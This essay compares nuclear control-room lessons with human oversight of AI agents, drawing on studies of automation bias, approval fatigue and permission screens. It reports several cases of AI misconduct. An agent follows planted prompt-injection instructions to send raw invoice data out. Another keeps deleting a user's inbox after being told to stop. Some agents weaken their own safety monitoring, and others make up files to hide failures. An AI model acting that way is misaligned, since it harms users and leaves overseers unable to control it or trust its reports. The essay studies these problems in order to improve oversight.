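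Bye considers language models a particular problem because they can invent answers. He contrasts systems that are right 94 per cent of the time with nuclear process control, which requires failure rates of around one in a million. The comparison is a little unfair to a system that only advises, since a wrong suggestion does no harm if the operator rejects it. But the operator has to recognise that it is wrong, possibly with little time and few other clues.

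Bye's "wild idea" is to have a language model mix good and bad advice to keep operators alert, like the test items planted for baggage screeners. But in a real emergency, a crew would have to spend time working out whether the advice was a test, so it would be safer to try this only in a simulator.

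## Which lessons hold for people who supervise AI systems?

A reactor operator who doubts an AI adviser can check independent instruments and rely on separate shutdown equipment, but a person who supervises an AI agent may have only a stream of text and an "approve" button. An agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that works through a task in many steps, such as reading email, editing files and running commands. Many agents ask the user for permission before a risky step, so their users are doing a form of supervisory control, mostly without training.

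Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people less prepared to take over, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies that argument to people who use AI agents. Nuclear specialists are making the connection too. At the NRC's 2026 conference session *Me, Myself, and AI*, the agency's human factors experts were on a panel about AI, remote operation and the human role.

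### Knowledge and power

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberate work to reduce an AI system's risks. People monitor the system and intervene when necessary. An overseer therefore needs enough understanding to see that something is wrong and enough control to change it. Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, call these "epistemic access" and "causal power". *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists two further conditions, self-control and fitting intentions, which roughly mean that the overseer stays attentive and wants to do the job well.

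A person approving an agent's actions can easily have full power to refuse a harmful one but see no reason to. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to reconcile some invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. A supplier's note contains planted instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the user sees no reason to refuse.

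*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) mentions the opposite case, in which the supervisor knew what was happening but couldn't prevent it. A safety researcher had told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and continued after being told to stop.

### How closely do people check?

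Automation bias means accepting an automated aid's output without seeking or weighing other evidence. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, reviews the research on this bias for people who assess nuclear safety documents. It can lead to errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, and errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice despite contrary evidence. In one set of cockpit simulations, pilots shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert, even though they had said they would not.

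Medicine has the most controlled experiments. In several, clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 6 to 11 per cent of cases after receiving automated guidance. A large randomised study from 2023 found that accurate AI advice raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased AI also gave explanations, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points.

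On these figures, such an aid would still help clinicians on average if its advice were that bad in fewer than about a fifth of cases, so the results don't mean that they should avoid using one. Stein also cites a 2025 trial in which GPT-4 raised doctors' accuracy in judging chest pain from 47 to 65 per cent for one patient group and from 63 to 80 per cent for another. The danger is that the average hides the cases where a doctor would have been right without the aid.

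People who approve agents' actions face a slightly different problem, because the requests are frequent and nearly always harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, since most of the requests are probably safe.

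In a test reported by the website Hyrax, human testers caught a disguised dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6 per cent). They blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Yet users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes, so they seem to use their judgement when a request is large enough to be meaningful.

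Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48 per cent said they read them carefully, 21 per cent approved by default, and 34 per cent had become less careful over time. In the full sample, 73 per cent believed they fully understood what their agents did, but 63 per cent expressed doubt about the actions agents claimed to be taking, so at least a third must have given both answers. Respondents were describing their own behaviour, so they probably check less thoroughly than they reported.

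### Show the effect, not the command

Many approval requests have a fault similar to that of the relief-valve light at Three Mile Island, which showed the signal sent to the valve rather than the valve's position. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but the script could contain any command.

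Hossain and colleagues tested a remedy with 80 volunteers, who each decided on 12 requests from a simulated agent. Half of the requests would have broken the user's original instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the next action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
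| The action's exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in words | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The facts came from a separate recorder, not from the agent's account of its own work. In the invoice example, the last screen showed that the file came from raw invoice rows and that the action would send it to the auditor.

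Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but the adjusted improvement was 7.9 points, with an interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse, so it could be chance. When the violation depended on several earlier steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 requests with either screen.

This is the best recent evidence for any of the nuclear lessons, and it supports the same lesson as the valve light. But it probably overstates how well people would do at work, because the volunteers faced an unsafe request every other time, while a real user might see hundreds of safe requests between unsafe ones. Even with the best screen, the volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

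### Test the person and the machine together

Nuclear regulators expect designers to test a new control room with operators, because a good display and a good crew can still work badly together. Yan's experiment shows why AI agents should also be tested with the people who supervise them. In it, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant for a day of errands and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 attempted actions went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

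One group approved every action. For another group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the person. The third group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

People who set standing rules blocked only about 40 per cent of the excessive actions, compared with 60 per cent for people who decided on each action individually and 54 per cent for those who had a model's help. The first group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant then asked, they approved 67 per cent of the excessive actions, compared with 40 per cent for people who decided on each action individually. Testing the software that applied the rules could not have revealed this difference in people's decisions.

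The result needs some caution because nothing real was at stake, Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group later than the others, and some people may have welcomed the extra help. For example, nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which counted as excessive.

Hossain and colleagues left a gap of this kind in their own work. They tested the violation-detection software without human reviewers, and it found 89.2 per cent of 120 violations. They tested the screens assuming that the stated effects were always correct. Nobody has measured what reviewers do when the software misses a violation and the screen shows a tidy but incomplete account. The medical experiments suggest that many would approve.

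### Rehearse the failures that rarely happen

Licensed crews practise accidents in a simulator because they may never see one at work. Stein reports that pilots who experience deliberate automation failures in training become less prone to automation bias, whereas warning them that failures are possible helps less. The training doesn't eliminate the bias. For nuclear safety reviewers who use AI, Stein recommends doing some reviews without it and secretly inserting errors to see whether people catch them.

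Mitchell and colleagues propose much the same for people who supervise agents. Employers would plant known errors in an agent's work, and a supervisor who missed one could be given a break, a different task or more training. Staff would also do the underlying job without AI at regular intervals. Planting errors takes time, and an employer could also use the results to judge staff, who may then learn to pass the test.

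No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether such drills improve the supervision of agents, but there is some evidence of the problem they are meant to solve. Gaube and colleagues cite a 2025 study at several hospitals as a sign that doctors who perform colonoscopies may lose skill after working with AI. The drills may cost less than they do in nuclear power, since copying an agent and a set of files is far easier than building a replica control room.

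Deciding what to rehearse is harder for AI systems than for nuclear plants. Plant instructors can start from a list of analysed accidents, although the 1994 simulator study showed how incomplete such a list can be. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers build agents to choose their own steps, so no one can list everything an agent might do wrong. Drills would have to cover general types of failure, such as a false report of success or an action outside the task.

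### A second checker may repeat the first one's mistake

Two checkers with the same information often fail together, a problem that the dependence formulas in human reliability analysis account for. Stein cites an experiment from 2000 in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that the automation had failed to flag. Gaube and colleagues identified a risk that two official overseers of a hiring system would each leave the checking to the other, though they worked through the case on paper and did not measure the effect.

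When an agent does the work, the second checker is often another model. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 39 per cent of respondents used another tool or agent to review an agent's work. If the two models had similar training, or read the same misleading document, they might well make the same mistake. Hossain and colleagues' recorder avoids part of this problem because it never reads the agent's description of its own actions.

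No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how much a person and a model checking the same agent tend to miss the same things. The Hyrax figures give a rough idea of what the person adds. Anthropic's automated checker blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 per cent. If the human testers' misses were unrelated to the checker's, about 9.5 per cent of the commands would get past both, compared with 11 per cent for the checker alone. If the same disguises fooled both, the person would add even less.

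Yan's results also suggest that a second checker helps only if the first one's warnings look different from routine requests. The model referred ten actions to each person, and seven of these were excessive, so a referral should have been a strong warning. But people approved 46 per cent of the excessive actions, a slightly higher rate than among people who saw all 18 actions. The people who received referrals may not have known how selective the model was.

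### Give someone the authority to stop

A licensed operator can shut down a reactor without asking a manager. Many users of coding agents have a similar power, and in the survey 69 per cent said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes measurements by Anthropic which suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often. These users may be moving from approving single steps to watching the whole task, which is closer to what a reactor crew does.

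The case of the deleted email shows that a typed instruction is not a reliable stop control. The control has to work through something the agent cannot ignore, such as software that cuts off its access to the inbox. Salerno and colleagues also recommend that tools let users rule out an entire approach, because an agent may respond to one rejected action by trying to do the same thing another way.

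Overseers also need their employer's permission to be thorough. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers not benefit from approving the agent's work, and that companies drop targets that reward speed over scrutiny. Stein makes a similar point about schedule pressure on nuclear reviewers. These recommendations are sensible, but no recent experiment seems to have compared AI overseers who have these protections with those who don't.

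Authority over the wrong equipment can also do harm. At Three Mile Island, the crew used their authority to cut back emergency cooling. By the same reasoning, a user should be able to stop an agent easily, but switching off the software that limits the agent should be much harder.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Reactor operators have several advantages that people who supervise AI agents rarely have. A reactor obeys known physics, and its design changes slowly. Engineers can describe its safe state: the control rods are in, water covers the core, and heat is being removed. Operators also hold licences and train on a replica of their own control room.

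AI systems lack the stable design of a nuclear plant, and this is a serious difference. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023), Mica Endsley, who studies situation awareness, argues that people supervise a machine using a mental model of how it works, and that AI makes such a model hard to form and harder to keep. Even developers may not know which features of a situation a trained system relies on, and its behaviour can change as it learns. Some of Endsley's remarks about what AI cannot do are out of date, but this argument doesn't depend on them. It applies even when an AI system does not learn in use, because companies often replace AI models and change how they work. In August 2026, for instance, Anthropic made automated approval the default on several Claude Code plans, which suddenly changed the user's job.

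Agents are also fast. Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, report that people can need ten minutes to observe, understand and act correctly in a crisis. An agent can take many steps in that time. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may not be feasible where many agents interact, and that engineers may have to set limits before the agents start work.

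Stopping an AI agent may not make things safe. Halting it halfway through moving a set of files can leave the files in a worse state than before. A reactor also still produces decay heat after a trip, but its designers know how much to expect.

The most troubling difference is that an agent can affect its own supervision. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reports that OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by making up files. They also warn of a feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the training may reward confident summaries over accurate ones.

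### What survives the objections

Known physics helped the designers of Three Mile Island more than it helped the crew, who did not realise that the coolant was boiling. The findings about that crew concern how people pay attention, form habits and explain what they see, which is the same whether they supervise a reactor or a language model. So the differences between the machines don't undermine the basic results, but they do make it unsafe to carry over numbers, such as how often a licensed crew catches a fault.

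Nuclear engineers left the fastest events to automatic equipment, and designers of agents can do the same. When Hossain and colleagues let their detection software block actions by itself, the share of unsafe effects that went through fell from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent for one agent. Anthropic also offers a sandbox, an isolated environment in which dangerous actions cannot reach anything important, although users have to configure it for each new capability. People then have fewer actions to approve under such limits, but they may be less prepared for whatever gets through.

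Designers can also create a safe state where none exists. Practitioners told Salerno and colleagues that they keep backups and records of earlier versions so that they can undo an agent's mistakes. This works for files, but not for a message or payment that has already been sent.

The open-ended nature of agents' work is a harder problem. Nuclear crews deal with unforeseen accidents partly by protecting a few safety functions, whatever the cause. Yan's categories of spending, sending, deleting and reading private data look like the start of a similar list. But engineers decide in advance what a crew must do when a safety function is in danger, whereas Yan's participants mostly put off the decision until the assistant asked. Such a list is much less useful if people have not decided beforehand how to respond.

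Stein thinks regulators can extend existing nuclear guidance to AI without treating AI as "uniquely unmanageable". This is convincing for the work Stein discusses, in which engineers use AI to review documents over months and several people examine each conclusion, but less so for an agent that acts within seconds on an email from a stranger.

Other critics accept the comparison but expect the problem to fade, because people may learn how far to trust agents as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. The falling catch rate within a session also suggests that practice alone can make people less careful, at least in the short term.

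Nuclear research has no good solution for an agent that weakens its supervision or misleads its supervisors. A stuck valve can mislead a crew, but it doesn't become more misleading because the crew tends to overlook certain readings. Methods for estimating human error assume that the machine's faults do not adapt to the person watching. Computer security research is probably a better guide, because it deals with attackers who do adapt.

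### What European law will require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act deals with human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes, for example, software for screening job applicants. Most ordinary coding assistants would probably fall outside it. As Saghafian and colleagues summarise the article, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that suit the risk and the setting. Overseers should be able to:

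- understand what the system can and cannot do
- notice problems and deal with them
- avoid relying on the system too much
- stop the system or change what it is doing.

Mitchell and colleagues also mention interpreting the system's output correctly and being able to disregard, override or reverse it. The list fits the research well because it covers both knowledge and power. Under an amendment in force since July 2026, the duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

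Critics argue that such rules assume people can do what experiments show they do poorly. Mitchell and colleagues write that these frameworks barely address whether overseers can realistically meet the requirements at each decision. The duty about over-reliance is one example. Making overseers aware of automation bias is unlikely to be enough, because a review that Stein cites found the bias even among people who had been told the system was imperfect.

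Gaube and colleagues add that oversight can become symbolic, and that the overseer may then take the blame for failures that designers or managers caused. Babcock & Wilcox similarly blamed the operators at Three Mile Island. For this reason, Johnsen and Park prefer the term "meaningful human control", which they use for the whole arrangement of people, technology and organisation, including staffing and training, and not just for one person's ability to monitor and intervene.

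The criticism is fair if a rule only requires a person to sit in front of a screen. But Article 14 sets requirements for how systems are designed, so regulators could also read it as banning high-risk systems that people cannot oversee in practice. A company would then struggle to defend an approval screen whose users missed six out of every seven dangerous requests in a test.

It is less clear whether regulators can enforce such a reading. Gaube and colleagues say the legal criteria are difficult to turn into tests, and that the standard ways of evaluating software may not be enough. If European regulators don't ask for a trial with real overseers, like the one the NRC expects for a new control room, a company might satisfy them by naming an overseer and printing a warning about automation bias.
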